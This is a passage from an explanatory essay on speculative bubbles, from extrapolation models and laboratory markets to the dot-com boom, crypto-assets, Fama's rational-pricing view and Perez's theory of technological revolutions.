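The price overshoots, falls below fundamental value and, after a few smaller swings, settles at 110. The fall begins without any bad news, because the gains get smaller. To keep S at 6.25, the price would have to rise by another 6.25 in period 3, but it rises by only 1.9. That smaller gain lowers the average, so enthusiasm weakens and the price falls. From then on, the losses lower S further. The 1.5 measures how strongly enthusiasm moves the price. If it were 2, the swings would never die away, and above 2 they would grow.

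In the full model, enthusiasm X follows the same kind of rule:

X(next) = θ × X + (1 − θ) × last price change

Barberis and colleagues use surveys of investors to set θ, which controls how slowly enthusiasm fades, at 0.9 per quarter. At that value, enthusiasm lasts long enough for a bubble to continue for years. In their main example, 70 percent of investors extrapolate. Good news over four quarters raises the expected final payout by 18, and the price rises by more than twice that. Investors who trade on fundamental value have sold everything by the third quarter of the boom, and they stay out of the market for two and a half years. Their absence makes the overpricing much worse, because it raises the multiplier on enthusiasm in the model's price formula from about 1.7 to 9.

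The model also explains why people trade so much during bubbles, which is puzzling if all the enthusiasts agree. Extrapolators weigh recent gains against the fear that the price is too high. When both are large, a small change in the weights leads to a large purchase or sale. In data from four historical bubbles, Barberis and colleagues found that past returns strongly predicted trading volume, as the model implies. This is better evidence for the model than the shape of the price curve, since they built the model to produce a rise and a fall.

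### Why informed traders do not stop it

An investor who thinks a share is overpriced can sell it short, which means borrowing it, selling it, and hoping to buy it back for less before returning it. If enough people did this, overpricing would disappear. Economists call the costs and risks that prevent them from doing so "limits to arbitrage". A short seller can gain no more than the sale price but can lose any amount if the share goes up. Many funds avoid short selling, and some informed investors prefer to buy into a bubble and try to sell before it bursts.

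When short selling is difficult, disagreement alone can push a price above what anyone thinks the share is worth. José Scheinkman and Wei Xiong developed this argument in 2003. Suppose two groups of investors agree that a share is worth 100. Tomorrow each group will independently revise its opinion to either 90 or 110, with equal probability. Pessimists can't sell short, so tomorrow's price will be the higher of the two opinions. That is 110 unless both groups revise down to 90, which happens one time in four. The average is 105, so both groups would pay up to 105 today for a share that they both value at 100. The extra 5 is the value of being able to sell to someone more optimistic.

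### Squeezing the bears: the bicycle mania

Demand for bicycles soared in 1890s Britain after inventions such as the pneumatic tyre made them practical. Quinn and Turner (2020) report in *Wheeler-Dealers* that an index of bicycle shares rose 258 percent in the first five months of 1896, and that nearly 700 bicycle companies went public between 1895 and 1897. Shares in the largest British companies barely moved in the main years of the boom. The law put few limits on short selling, but investors still had reason to fear it. By the end of 1898, the bicycle index had lost about three-quarters of its peak value.

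Observers recognised the overpricing at the time. *The Economist* wrote in June 1896 that company promoters showed "a very robust faith in the gullibility of the average investor". Traders in Birmingham and London could sell shares for later delivery without borrowing them first. In *Squeezing the Bears*, Quinn (2016) argues that they held back because they feared being caught in a corner, in which somebody buys up all the available shares and sets the price short sellers must pay for the shares they have promised to deliver.

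The Bagot Pneumatic Tyre Company offered 200,000 shares at £1 in 1896, and the public applied for only 20,000. This was a clear sign that £1 was too high, and traders sold more than 8,000 shares short. But the promoter, T. Hewitt Myring, had been buying shares and had persuaded other holders to keep theirs off the market. A Dublin investor named Hamlyn had sold 200 shares short at about £1.16. His brokers found 100 for him at £4.50 each and had to buy the rest from Myring at £21 each. Hamlyn lost £2,319 on a trade that could have earned him at most £231. He refused to pay, and his brokers sued him and won.

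Hamlyn had been right about the company, which never paid a dividend and was dissolved in 1902. Quinn puts the short sellers' total losses at £28,398 or more. He also finds that shares in the companies most vulnerable to a corner fell furthest in the crash of 1897, even after allowing for differences in the companies' performance, which suggests these shares had been especially overpriced. A newspaper had already warned of the danger of corners, but the first one began in the autumn of 1896, after the steepest rise in prices. Fear of being cornered therefore explains why prices stayed high into March 1897 better than it explains why they had trebled.

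### Did new supplies of shares end the dot-com boom?

In February 2000, short sellers of internet shares had trouble finding shares to borrow. *DotCom Mania*, by Ofek and Richardson, shows that they had already borrowed a larger proportion of internet companies' shares than of other companies', and on worse terms. The paper also compares share prices with the prices of options. Certain combinations of options pay the same as owning the share, so if the share costs more, anyone who can short it freely would sell it and buy the options. Yet even after trading costs, the share cost more than the equivalent options in 36 percent of the cases checked for internet companies, compared with 24 percent for other companies.

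When a company goes public, its founders and early backers usually sign a lock-up, a promise not to sell their shares for a set time, most often six months. A typical internet company sold only about a fifth of its shares to the public, so the rest stayed off the market. Many lock-ups ended around the peak of the boom, and a large number of shares became available. Ofek and Richardson found that internet shares fell by as much as 33 percent relative to the index in the six months after their lock-ups expired. They conclude that the expiries helped to burst the bubble by letting in owners with a more sober view of what the companies were worth.

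Schultz (2006), in *Downward Sloping Demand Curves, the Supply of Shares*, tested whether newly released shares caused the collapse in internet stocks. The 456 internet companies studied lost 58 percent of their share value on average between 10 March and 17 April 2000. Companies whose lock-ups were still in force did worse than those whose lock-ups had expired, the opposite of what would be expected if newly released shares had caused the collapse. The number of lock-ups expiring on a given day also had almost no effect on that day's internet returns.

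Schultz did find that an individual company's shares fell about 7 percent relative to the market in the six days up to the end of its lock-up. So extra supply lowered prices, but far too little to explain a fall of 58 percent in five weeks. Ofek and Richardson allow for a wider effect, in which falls in some shares weaken the optimism that supports the rest. That could explain why shares with lock-ups still in force also fell, but in that case investors' changing beliefs caused most of the decline. In the extrapolation model, too, a slowdown in gains is enough to trigger a fall.

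### Bubbles in the laboratory

Economists can rarely measure fundamental value in real markets, so they have built experimental markets in which they set it. In *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets*, Smith, Suchanek and Williams (1988) let volunteers trade a share that paid a random dividend after each of 15 or 30 rounds and was then worthless. In the standard 15-round version, the dividend averaged 24 cents a round, so the share was worth $3.60 at the start and 24 cents less after each round. The experimenters announced the remaining value before each round, and the traders kept their profits. Prices still rose far above value and then crashed in 14 of 22 experiments.

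Porter and Smith's *Stock Market Bubbles in the Laboratory* reviews 72 markets built on this design. Inexperienced traders typically pushed prices to two or three times fundamental value. Business people and professional share dealers did no better than students. When the experimenters asked traders to forecast the next round's price, the average forecast missed every jump and turning point and caught up one round later. Traders were projecting recent prices forward, much as the extrapolation model assumes.

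The review also reports that bubbles became much larger when experimenters lent traders money to buy shares. Among inexperienced traders, the usual measure of the price swing averaged 3.64 with loans and 1.21 without. This supports the emphasis on credit, though the result comes from only two markets. Allowing short selling did not shrink bubbles significantly. In one variation, three graduate students who had read the 1988 study could sell short while trading against newcomers. The newcomers bought so eagerly that the students had reached their selling limit by round 11. Against people who had traded once before, the students kept prices near fundamental value. Limits on short selling may help bubbles grow, but removing them doesn't always prevent bubbles.

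Porter and Smith report that prices stayed close to value when the same group came back for a third session, suggesting that experience prevents bubbles. Kopányi-Peuker and Weber (2021) challenge this in *Experience Does not Eliminate Bubbles*, using two other designs. In one, participants traded, and in the other they only forecast prices while a computer traded for them. They ran every market three times, and large bubbles persisted.

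Some laboratory bubbles may come more from confusion than from speculation. In 2001 Lei, Noussair and Plott made every participant either a buyer or a seller, so that nobody could buy a share to resell it, and bubbles appeared anyway. Tucker and Xu (2024), in *Nonspeculative Bubbles Revisited*, repeated the test with more markets and more consistent rules. From the seventh round on, buyers on average paid more for a share than it could return even if every remaining dividend were the highest possible. Tucker and Xu suspect that the design partly caused these bubbles, because a participant who has only cash and may only buy has little to do except buy. In another experiment they removed the motive to speculate but left the rest of the market unchanged, and the bubbles largely disappeared.

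*A Review of Research into Smith, Suchanek and Williams Markets* draws on 33 published articles and 25 working papers that use the 1988 design, so the basic finding, that people can create a bubble even when they know the fundamental value, is secure. Applying it to technology shares takes more care, because a laboratory share loses value on a known schedule and expires within about two hours, while nobody knows what a young company will be worth in ten years. The experiments also don't show how often people create such bubbles outside the laboratory.

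Researchers have recently replaced the volunteers with AI models. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, found that AI traders also extrapolate and reproduce several of the 1988 results. They could make the bubbles larger or smaller by changing the models' instructions. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about whether such models behave like human traders, so it is too early to treat them as stand-ins for people.

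### New names and crypto-assets

Changing a company's name doesn't change its business, so name changes are a useful test of whether investors react to fashion. Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001), in *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, studied companies that announced new internet-style names, such as ones ending in ".com". Over the ten days around the announcement, their shares gained about 74 percent more than would normally be expected. The gain was similar whether or not the company did much business online.

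The result fits imitation well, because investors seem to have paid for the label. But Cooper and colleagues found no reversal in the period they followed, and prices ought to have fallen back if the rise was purely a mistake. The most likely explanation is that the companies joined a sector whose shares were all overpriced, so their prices could hold up for as long as the sector's did.

Companies later began adding words such as "crypto" to their names, according to the University of Utah's Eccles School, where Cooper teaches. In December 2017 a drinks company, Long Island Iced Tea, renamed itself Long Blockchain, and its shares nearly tripled in a day. Bitcoin, the largest crypto-asset, rose from about $1,000 to almost $20,000 that year, then fell to around $3,200 by December 2018. In the next boom it reached about $69,000 in November 2021, and a year later it traded below $16,000.

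Credit played a larger part in the second boom. TerraUSD was a crypto-asset designed to stay at one dollar. A service called Anchor paid people who deposited TerraUSD nearly 20 percent a year, much more than it earned from its borrowers. This was Ponzi finance in Minsky's sense. TerraUSD collapsed in May 2022. The following month Celsius, which took crypto deposits and lent them out, stopped withdrawals, and it soon filed for bankruptcy.

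Crypto-assets are in some ways the clearest case for this view. Bitcoin pays no income, so most buyers can profit only by reselling it at a higher price, and nobody can calculate its fundamental value by discounting future income. Some economists conclude that any price above zero is a bubble, while others compare bitcoin to gold, which also pays no income and has kept a high price for centuries. Bitcoin crashed after peaks in 2017 and 2021, then passed $100,000 in December 2024, well above both peaks. Whether the two earlier booms were bubbles depends on which view of bitcoin's value is right.

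### Seeing the stages at the time

Critics object that the stages are easy to identify only afterwards. Displacements happen all the time, and most don't lead to bubbles. Insiders sell in every rising market, and every market has some "new era" story. Kindleberger's definition makes the problem worse, since a rise of 15 to 40 months counts as a bubble only if prices then implode.

Some people have identified bubbles before they burst. In LSE's *Q and A with Robert McCauley on Manias, Panics and Crashes* (2023), McCauley says that Kindleberger identified a mania in international lending in 1978, years before Mexico and Brazil nearly defaulted in 1982. He also credits Shiller with identifying the bubbles of the late 1990s and mid-2000s, and Robert Aliber, who took over Kindleberger's book, with identifying the American and Icelandic ones in 2004–06. These are real successes, but we can infer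 little about the forecasters' accuracy without knowing how often they raised false alarms.

Surveys are stronger evidence that historians aren't just reading extrapolation into events after a crash, because researchers record the answers before anyone knows what will happen. Barberis and colleagues cite surveys in which American homebuyers expected prices to grow much as they had recently, and others in which stock market investors did the same, including during the internet boom. Surveys also show that some investors take part in a boom without expecting it to last. According to Financial History (2021), Shiller and two Japanese colleagues found in 1989, at the peak of Japan's boom, that 39 percent of institutional investors there were recommending shares even though they expected prices to fall in the long term.

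A survey taken during a boom can show that buyers are extrapolating from past gains, or that they plan to sell before prices fall, but not that the price is wrong. Investors would also have high hopes after gains that the technology fully justified. Barberis and colleagues leave open whether past stock market booms were irrational.

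## The view that technology booms and busts can be rational

Investors who think carefully and pay fair prices can still lose most of their money when new information arrives. Eugene Fama of the University of Chicago, who shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics with Shiller, believes that people who talk about bubbles usually overlook this possibility. In his Nobel lecture, *Two Pillars of Asset Pricing* (2013), he defined a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". By this definition, a rise and fall count as a bubble only if someone can show beforehand that the fall is coming.

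Fama doubts that anyone can predict bubbles. Alpha Architect's *Are Stock Market Bubbles Identifiable* quotes his conclusion that there is "no reliable evidence that stock market price declines are ever predictable". If investors could tell that a share was about to fall, its owners would sell immediately and push the price down. A few correct warnings don't persuade him, because so many people make forecasts that some will be right by luck. In WABE's *What’s A Bubble?*, Fama said that Shiller would convince him by predicting the next ten bubbles, and Shiller answered that he probably could if he lived long enough.

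In a 2016 Chicago Booth Review debate with the behavioural economist Richard Thaler, Fama said that the market never returned to its level at the time of Greenspan's "irrational exuberance" remark. This is wrong for technology shares, because in October 2002 the Nasdaq was back at its August 1996 level, four months before the remark. Fama's broader claim has held up better, though *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2019) tested it on American industries since 1926 and found it only partly right.

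### The joint-hypothesis problem

Calling a price too high requires a theory of what it should have been. Suppose investors expect a share to pay $100 in ten years, and it sells for $51 today. An economist who believes investors require a 10 percent annual return on such shares will value it at $39 and call it overpriced. But if investors require only 7 percent, $51 is the right price. Nobody can observe the required return, so every test of whether prices are right is also a test of some theory of required returns. Fama calls this the joint-hypothesis problem.

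Institutional Investor's *The Great Divide Over Market Efficiency* gives the standard example. In the capital asset pricing model, a share's expected return depends only on how strongly the share moves with the market. Researchers tested this model together with the idea that markets get prices right, and the data contradicted the combination. The test couldn't show whether the model, the idea about markets, or both were wrong.

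The problem makes Fama's position as hard to prove as to disprove. In The Joe Walker Podcast's *Eugene Fama — For Whom is the Market Efficient?*, he said that testing a theory of required returns takes a lifetime of data. He regards market efficiency, the idea that prices reflect all available information, as a good approximation. He himself raises failures such as momentum, a short-lived tendency of rising shares to keep rising, which he can't explain by risk.

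### Why uncertainty can raise a price

Lubos Pástor and Pietro Veronesi, also at Chicago, have tried to show that a rational market could have produced the prices of the dot-com boom. Their argument starts from the fact that, because growth compounds, uncertainty about a company's growth rate raises its expected value. The young company in the earlier example, which starts with earnings of $1 million and reinvests them for ten years, is worth $59 million today if its earnings are certain to grow 22.5 percent a year. If the growth rate is instead equally likely to be 15 or 30 percent, the company is worth either $31 million or $106 million, which averages $69 million. That is 17 percent more, although the expected growth rate is still 22.5 percent.

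The general formula is short. If the growth rate follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean g and standard deviation s, a company's expected size after T years, relative to its size today, is

exp(gT) × exp(s²T²/2)

The first factor is how far the company would grow if g were certain. The second is the extra from uncertainty, and it rises quickly with both s and T:

| Standard deviation of yearly growth | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years |
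|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 5% | 1.13 | 1.32 | 1.65 |
| 10% | 1.65 | 3.08 | 7.39 |

Uncertainty about growth makes the average company 3.08 times as large after 15 years as it would otherwise have been, but leaves the size of the typical company unchanged. A company whose growth is one standard deviation above average ends up 4.5 times as large as the typical company, while one whose growth is one standard deviation below average ends up about a fifth as large. A few giants pull up the average, and an investor who can't tell which companies will become giants should pay a price based on that average.

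Pástor and Veronesi (2004), in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?*, used this argument against Ofek and Richardson, who had calculated the growth needed to justify internet share prices as if investors knew the growth rate. In one of their examples, a share costs 50 times its yearly dividend and investors require a return of 20 percent. If the growth rate is certain, the dividend has to grow 18 percent a year forever to justify that price. If the growth rate is uncertain, with every rate in a range equally likely and a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, an average of 13.06 percent is enough.

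The example also shows how much of the price can depend on the best outcomes. The possible dividend growth rates run from about 6 percent to just under 20 percent a year, and a dividend that grew 20 percent a year forever would make the share infinitely valuable. About two-thirds of the share's value comes from the top tenth of the range, and investors have hardly any evidence about outcomes that extreme.

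### Pricing the Nasdaq at its peak

Pástor and Veronesi applied a fuller model to the Nasdaq on 10 March 2000, when its companies were worth 8.55 times their book value (their assets minus their debts, as recorded in their accounts). They assumed that these companies would earn 3 percentage points a year more on their book value than established companies did, and that this advantage would last 20 years on average before competition ended it. They also assumed an equity premium, the extra return that investors require from shares over safe assets, of 3 percent a year.

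With no uncertainty about long-run profits, the model gives a ratio of 4.87, far below the real one. With a standard deviation of 3.38 percentage points, it gives 8.55. Since nobody can observe this uncertainty directly, Pástor and Veronesi checked it against volatility, which is how much returns vary. Investors who are very unsure about a company should react strongly to news, so its share price should move a lot. The model implies annual volatility of 47 percent. The Nasdaq's was 41 percent in March 2000 and averaged 47 percent over the year.

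The check works only for some values of the equity premium. With the other assumptions unchanged, the results are:

| Equity premium | Uncertainty needed to match the price | Volatility that follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.1 points | 28% |
| 3% | 3.4 points | 47% |
| 5% | 4.6 points | 76% |
| 7% | 5.8 points | 126% |

A premium of 3 percent was a reasonable guess at the time, since it was the median answer in a 2001 survey of 510 academics. But someone who preferred 5 percent would have to assume even higher profits for Nasdaq companies to match both the price and the volatility.

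The results for individual companies are mixed. The model can justify the share prices of Microsoft, Intel and Dell without assuming any profit advantage. Yahoo's price, at 78 times book value, requires an advantage of 4 points. Under that assumption, Yahoo has a one in 152 chance of matching Microsoft's average profitability over the previous 12 years, which seems reasonable. The prices of Amazon and Priceline require an advantage of about 10 points a year for 15 years, although both companies were making enormous losses.

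Pástor and Veronesi explain the fall in the same way. Nasdaq companies' return on book value dropped from 9 percent in 1999 to −3 percent in 2000. Investors who are very unsure about long-run profits should revise their estimates a lot after such news. In the model, the expected advantage shrinks from 3 points to 0.9, and the ratio of market to book value falls from 6.9 at the end of 1999 to 3.4 a year later, close to the actual ratio of 3.5.

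The figures match closely, but they are year-end figures. It's much harder to find profit news that would justify the average internet company's 58 percent loss in five weeks that spring. Volatility doesn't settle whether prices were rational either, because investors who extrapolate also make prices swing. Pástor and Veronesi accept that some investors behaved irrationally. They claim only that irrationality isn't needed to explain prices in March 2000, and their calculation supports that claim if its assumptions are right.

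### How success can lower share prices

Uncertainty raises a share's value only if investors don't demand a higher return for bearing it. In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, Pástor and Veronesi (2009) built a second model to show how that condition can hold early in a technology's life and fail later.

While few companies use a technology, its failure hurts only their shareholders, and an investor who also owns many other shares loses little. Economists call such a risk diversifiable. Once the whole economy runs on the technology, a disappointment lowers almost everyone's income, and owning a variety of shares gives little protection. Investors then require a higher return, so they pay less today for the same expected income.

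In the model, a few small companies use the new technology while the rest of the economy watches how productive it is, then switches permanently if the estimated gain passes a threshold. Good news about the technology raises the small companies' expected income, but it also makes the switch more likely. That makes more of the risk economy-wide, which raises the return investors require. While the switch is unlikely, the effect on income is larger and share prices rise. When the switch is close, the higher required return outweighs it, and prices fall even though the technology has succeeded.

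This reversal can be large. When the economy adopts the technology, the exponent s²T²/2 in the formula for uncertainty is multiplied by 1 − 2γ, where γ measures how strongly people dislike risk. Pástor and Veronesi set γ at 4, so the multiplier is −7. A standard deviation of 2 percentage points over 15 years raises a company's value by about 5 percent while the risk is diversifiable. Once the risk is economy-wide, the same standard deviation lowers the value by about 27 percent if everything else stays the same.

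Oddly, this means that close to the switch, slightly worse news about the technology raises the value of the companies that pioneered it, because the risk then stays contained. The 2004 explanation, in which the Nasdaq fell because profits were disappointing, fits the events of 2000 more naturally. The two explanations can be combined, since a technology can make the economy more productive while competition passes the benefit to customers and workers. But if defenders of rational pricing can attribute a crash to either good or bad news, their theory is difficult to refute.

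### American railroads before the Civil War

Pástor and Veronesi tested the second model on American railroads between 1830 and 1861, partly because nobody seemed to have analysed those share prices before. Track grew from 23 miles in 1830 to 2,808 in 1840, but the railroad's future was still in doubt. Waterways were cheaper and carried most of the country's freight in the late 1840s. Some critics thought railroads were more efficient than a good turnpike but less efficient than a canal, and others feared that sparks would set fire to fields.

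U.S. railroad track grew from 9,021 miles in 1850 to 30,626 in 1860. The first railroad bridge over the Mississippi opened in 1856. That same year, builders completed California's first railroad and the 705-mile Illinois Central, then the longest railroad in the world. By the end of the decade, railroads had taken much of the passenger traffic from canals and rivers.

Share prices fell as the technology succeeded. Between June 1853 and October 1857, the index of railroad shares fell 58 percent and that of other shares fell 34 percent. Railroad shares also became more exposed to economy-wide risk. Their beta, which measures how much they move when other shares move by 1 percent, rose from about 0.2 in 1850 to about 1.8 in 1856, then dropped to about 1.0 after 1857. The model predicts this pattern if the economy adopted railroads around 1857.

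Before 1848, the records give usable returns for at most five railroad companies in any month, and each estimate of beta rests on only 36 monthly figures. The price indexes also leave out dividends and drift downwards for much of the period, so they show the fall much more clearly than any boom before it.

The financial panic of 1857 is a rival explanation. An embezzlement at the Ohio Life Insurance and Trust Company shook confidence that August, a large shipment of the government's gold sank in September, and banks failed in October. Pástor and Veronesi reply that share prices had started falling and interest rates had started rising months before the banks failed. This is evidence against bank failures as the original cause, but Kindleberger's sequence also includes a period of distress before the panic. Another problem is that Pástor and Veronesi chose 1857 as the date of adoption partly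 because prices reached their low that year, so they are testing the model and the date together.

### The internet, and why the pattern appears only afterwards

The records for the internet are much better. The Nasdaq's beta against shares on the older New York exchanges rose from 1.0 in 1997 to 2.0 in mid-2002. Volatility rose in both groups, to 47 percent for the Nasdaq and 21 percent for the New York shares. American productivity growth then rose from 1 percent a year in 2002 to 2.5 percent in 2004, as we would expect if businesses had adopted the internet widely by 2002.

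The rise in beta is the best evidence for the model, because explanations based on investors' psychology don't usually predict it. Pástor and Veronesi also cite a study by Sreedhar Bharath and Siva Viswanathan of 252 traditional companies that launched commercial websites. Companies that launched them before March 2000 took on more company-specific risk, while those that launched them later took on more economy-wide risk. However, Gerard Hoberg and Gordon Phillips found strong support for the model in competitive industries but not in concentrated ones. The model also doesn't cover overbuilding, such as the optical fibre laid in the 1990s and still unused in 2009. Pástor and Veronesi allow that irrationality may have contributed to it.

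In this theory, nobody can predict the fall in prices, even though it happens in most technological revolutions. Pástor and Veronesi simulated 50,000 histories of a new technology, and only about 2 percent ended in wide adoption. In those histories, prices typically rose and then fell for about five years. Across all 50,000, investors earned on average exactly what they had expected. Historians study railroads and the internet because those technologies were widely adopted, so their cases correspond to the 2 percent. Investors at the time didn't know whether the technologies would be widely adopted.

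People can therefore use the theory to make a forecast only if they already know that a technology will be widely adopted. Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues (2026), in *The AI boom*, use that kind of reasoning to argue that AI shares are likely to fall even if their prices are rational. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) notes that these models make "no predictions about when that boom will end".

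### Bubbles that buyers enter knowingly

Buyers can also be rational when a price really is above fundamental value. In a rational bubble, they know that they are overpaying but expect to be able to resell at a gain large enough to cover the risk of collapse. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, trace the idea to Olivier Blanchard and Mark Watson's work of 1982, among others. They split the price into two parts:

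price = fundamental value + bubble

The bubble has to earn the required return on average, counting the years in which it bursts. Suppose that investors require 5 percent a year and that the bubble has a 20 percent chance of vanishing each year. If it survives, it must grow by a factor G such that

0.8 × G + 0.2 × 0 = 1.05

so G is 1.3125. The bubble has to grow about 31 percent a year while it lasts. If it starts at $100, it develops like this:

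| Year | Size if it survives | Chance that it has survived |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $131 | 80% |
| 2 | $172 | 64% |
| 3 | $226 | 51% |
| 5 | $389 | 33% |
| 10 | $1,517 | 11% |

A riskier bubble has to grow faster. If the yearly chance of collapse were 40 percent, the bubble would need to grow 75 percent a year.

An observer who knew all the numbers in this example could say that the bubble had an 89 percent chance of bursting within ten years, but could not predict when. The chance for the coming year would always be 20 percent, however long the bubble had already lasted. Someone who sold the share short would gain nothing on average, because the rare large profit would only offset the frequent losses. So a rational bubble can exist without the predictable decline that Fama's definition requires.

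The theory's weakness is that it needs an endless supply of later buyers. If everyone knows the last date on which anybody will buy, nobody will overpay just before it, so nobody will overpay earlier either, and the bubble never starts. The bubbles in the laboratory markets of Smith, Suchanek and Williams therefore can't have been rational, because the shares expired on a known date. A company's shares have no expiry date, but a bubble that grows 31 percent a year would eventually cost more than all the wealth in the world. The theory also doesn't explain why a bubble starts, or why it starts in technology shares.

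### 3Com and Palm

Thaler's strongest evidence against Fama is a case where prices can be judged without knowing what a company is worth. Palm made handheld computers and belonged to 3Com, which made networking equipment. On 2 March 2000, eight days before the Nasdaq peaked, 3Com sold about 5 percent of Palm to the public. It planned to give the rest to its own shareholders later that year, at about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share. Palm closed that day at $95. Each 3Com share therefore included a claim to more than $140 of Palm shares, plus a stake in the rest of 3Com, but it closed at $82.

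Thaler and Owen Lamont published an analysis of the case in 2003. When Thaler raised it in the debate, Fama replied that the rest of a company can be unprofitable. Thaler said that here the rest was the only profitable part. Even a failing business couldn't have explained the gap, because shareholders aren't liable for a company's debts, so a share can't be worth less than zero.

An investor could in principle have bought one 3Com share, sold 1.5 Palm shares short, and waited for 3Com to hand over the Palm shares. But so few Palm shares were publicly traded that short sellers had trouble finding any to borrow. These limits to arbitrage explain why the gap lasted, but not why anyone bought Palm shares directly when they could get them more cheaply through 3Com.

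Thaler's other example is a fund with the ticker symbol CUBA. It owned no Cuban assets, and for years its shares traded at 10 to 15 percent below the value of its assets. When President Obama announced that he would relax relations with Cuba, the price jumped to 70 percent above the value of the assets, which hadn't changed. Thaler said the price took about a year to come back down.

Fama accepts that such things happen but calls them anecdotes, and he regards them as exceptions that involve small companies. He said of GameStop, the video-game retailer whose shares soared when many small investors bought them, that a price can "get out of line" if enough people rush to buy. Thaler answers that these exceptions are among the few cases in which anyone can compare a price with a known value, and that a market that misprices the easy cases may do worse on the hard ones.

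Neither can prove his side, but Palm is more relevant to the dot-com boom than Fama allows. Palm was overpriced when few of its shares were available and short selling was difficult. Many internet companies were in a similar position because lock-ups kept most of their shares off the market. Microsoft and Cisco, however, were each worth around $500 billion, and their shares were easy to trade. Similar overpricing is therefore much more plausible for pure-play internet companies than for the largest companies in the Nasdaq.

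### Inexperienced investors

Goldfarb and Kirsch treat an influx of inexperienced investors as a sign of a bubble. Pástor and Veronesi's two models each contain a single representative investor who never trades with anyone, so the models can't explain why newcomers arrive during a boom or why people trade so much. Internet shares, for example, changed hands about three times as often as other shares.

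Pástor and Veronesi suggest an extension in which investors receive different information about future profits. These investors would disagree about what a share is worth and trade with one another, especially when uncertainty was high. This could explain the heavy trading, but not why newcomers would join after prices had risen. A defender could add that online brokers made trading cheaper in the 1990s, or that people became interested in internet companies once they had used the internet. Either could bring in newcomers without making prices wrong.

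Investors' expectations are harder to reconcile with the rational account. The calculation for March 2000 works best if investors required an unusually small extra return from shares in general, and so were content to expect modest gains. But surveys taken during the internet boom found that investors expected large gains to continue. People who buy for that reason may happen to pay a fair price, but they aren't reasoning as the model assumes.

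## The view that speculation pays for useful building

Carlota Perez, a Venezuelan economist of innovation, and William Janeway, a venture capitalist and Cambridge academic, accept that investors often overpay for new technologies, but they are more interested in what the money builds. A railway or a cable network can be worth far more to a country than it earns for its owners.

Suppose a network costs $100 million. It will earn its owners $60 million in today's money and save its users another $80 million, which the owners can't charge for. The network is worth building, but no investor who knows these figures will fund it. If investors wrongly expect to earn $110 million, they will build it and lose $40 million, but the country will still gain $40 million. If users would save only $20 million, the same mistake would leave the country $20 million worse off. Speculation of this kind therefore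 benefits the country only if users gain more than investors lose, and evidence that people used the network isn't enough to show that.

### Perez's five technological revolutions

Perez published her scheme in 2002, in the book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*. She counts five revolutions since 1771, each a family of related technologies with its own cheap input and its own network, such as coal and railways. Perez (2009), in *Technological revolutions and techno-economic paradigms*, dates each one from a breakthrough that opened a new field for profitable invention. Perez (2009), in *Technological roots and structural implications of the double bubble*, adds the bubble and crash that came midway:

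| Revolution | Starting event | Bubble | Crash | Period of wider prosperity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution | Arkwright's cotton mill, 1771 | Canal mania | 1793 | Great British leap |
| Steam and railways | Test of the *Rocket* locomotive, 1829 | Railway Mania | 1847 | Victorian boom |
| Steel, electricity and heavy engineering | Carnegie's steel plant, 1875 | Railways, ports and telegraphs worldwide, financed mainly from London | 1890–93 | Belle Époque |
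| Oil, cars and mass production | Ford's Model T, 1908 | Roaring twenties | 1929 | Post-war boom |
| Information and telecommunications | Intel's microprocessor, 1971 | Internet mania, then the financial boom of the 2000s | 2000 and 2007–08 | Still to come, in Perez's view |

A revolution begins with irruption, when a few entrepreneurs find backers for the new technology. In the frenzy that follows, investors pour in money and share prices stop reflecting profits. A crash then begins the turning point, a time of recession and political conflict in which governments may rewrite the rules. If they do, synergy follows, when the new industries grow steadily and more people share the gains. In maturity, markets fill up, profits shrink, and investors with idle money start looking for the next revolution. Perez groups irruption and frenzy as the installation period, and synergy and maturity as the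 deployment period. Each period lasts about 20 to 30 years.

### Why finance overshoots before institutions adapt

*Finance and technical change* (Perez, 2004) starts with the difference between manufacturers and financiers. An established manufacturer has its capital in plant, trained staff and suppliers, so it defends the technology it knows. Financiers can move their money when profits shrink. As profitable improvements to an old technology run out, financiers lend abroad, speculate, and back outsiders with new ideas.

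A few outsiders make fortunes and others copy them. Part of the optimism that follows is sound, because by then engineers can join rivers with canals or cities with railways. Engineers can't know whether enough customers will pay once rivals have built canals and railways too, but investors see that the technology works and conclude that the business is safe.

Networks benefit most from this mistake. A network usually has to reach most places before it is very useful, so its owners spend heavily at the start and wait years for profits. Investors who want dividends will refuse to fund it, but those who expect to resell their shares within months have no reason to mind the wait.

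Governments adapt late because they have no competitors to force them. Perez estimates that public institutions typically lag companies by 20 to 30 years in adopting new ways of organising work. A crash causes losses, exposes fraud and angers the public, pushing politicians to restrain finance and spread income more widely. After the Second World War, for instance, welfare states and cheap suburban housing gave workers the means to buy cars and electrical appliances.

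Unlike Kindleberger and Minsky, Perez calls these bubbles "the result of opportunity pull rather than of easy credit push". Her point about networks is the most convincing part of the argument because it explains why speculators would fund something that patient investors would not. It doesn't show that a country needs a bubble to get a network, a question Perez leaves open.

### Productive bubbles and social bubbles

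Janeway judges a bubble by what speculators buy and where they get the money. Speculation in a new network leaves the network behind, while speculation in existing houses leaves very little. Like Minsky, he considers borrowed money more dangerous. Janeway (2025) argues that the dot-com boom did well on both measures. It built the internet's infrastructure, mostly with money from the stock market, and central banks easily contained the damage. In his 2015 talk *Productive Bubbles*, he argued that such bubbles are essential to inventions that transform markets. Nobody can calculate the return on a truly new technology, so investors who insist on a calculation will never fund it.

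Monika Gisler and Didier Sornette, then both at ETH Zurich, extended the idea to projects that have no share price. Their "social bubble hypothesis" holds that enthusiasts encourage one another until they commit far more money and effort than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify. One of their cases is the Apollo programme, which cost about $25 billion. In the mid-1960s, NASA took more than 4 percent of US federal spending. Astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969, but public interest soon faded and the last crew left in 1972. They also studied the Human Genome Project with Ryan Woodard. Governments and a rival company, Celera, raced to read human DNA, and the project finished in 2003, long before most of the promised medicines existed.

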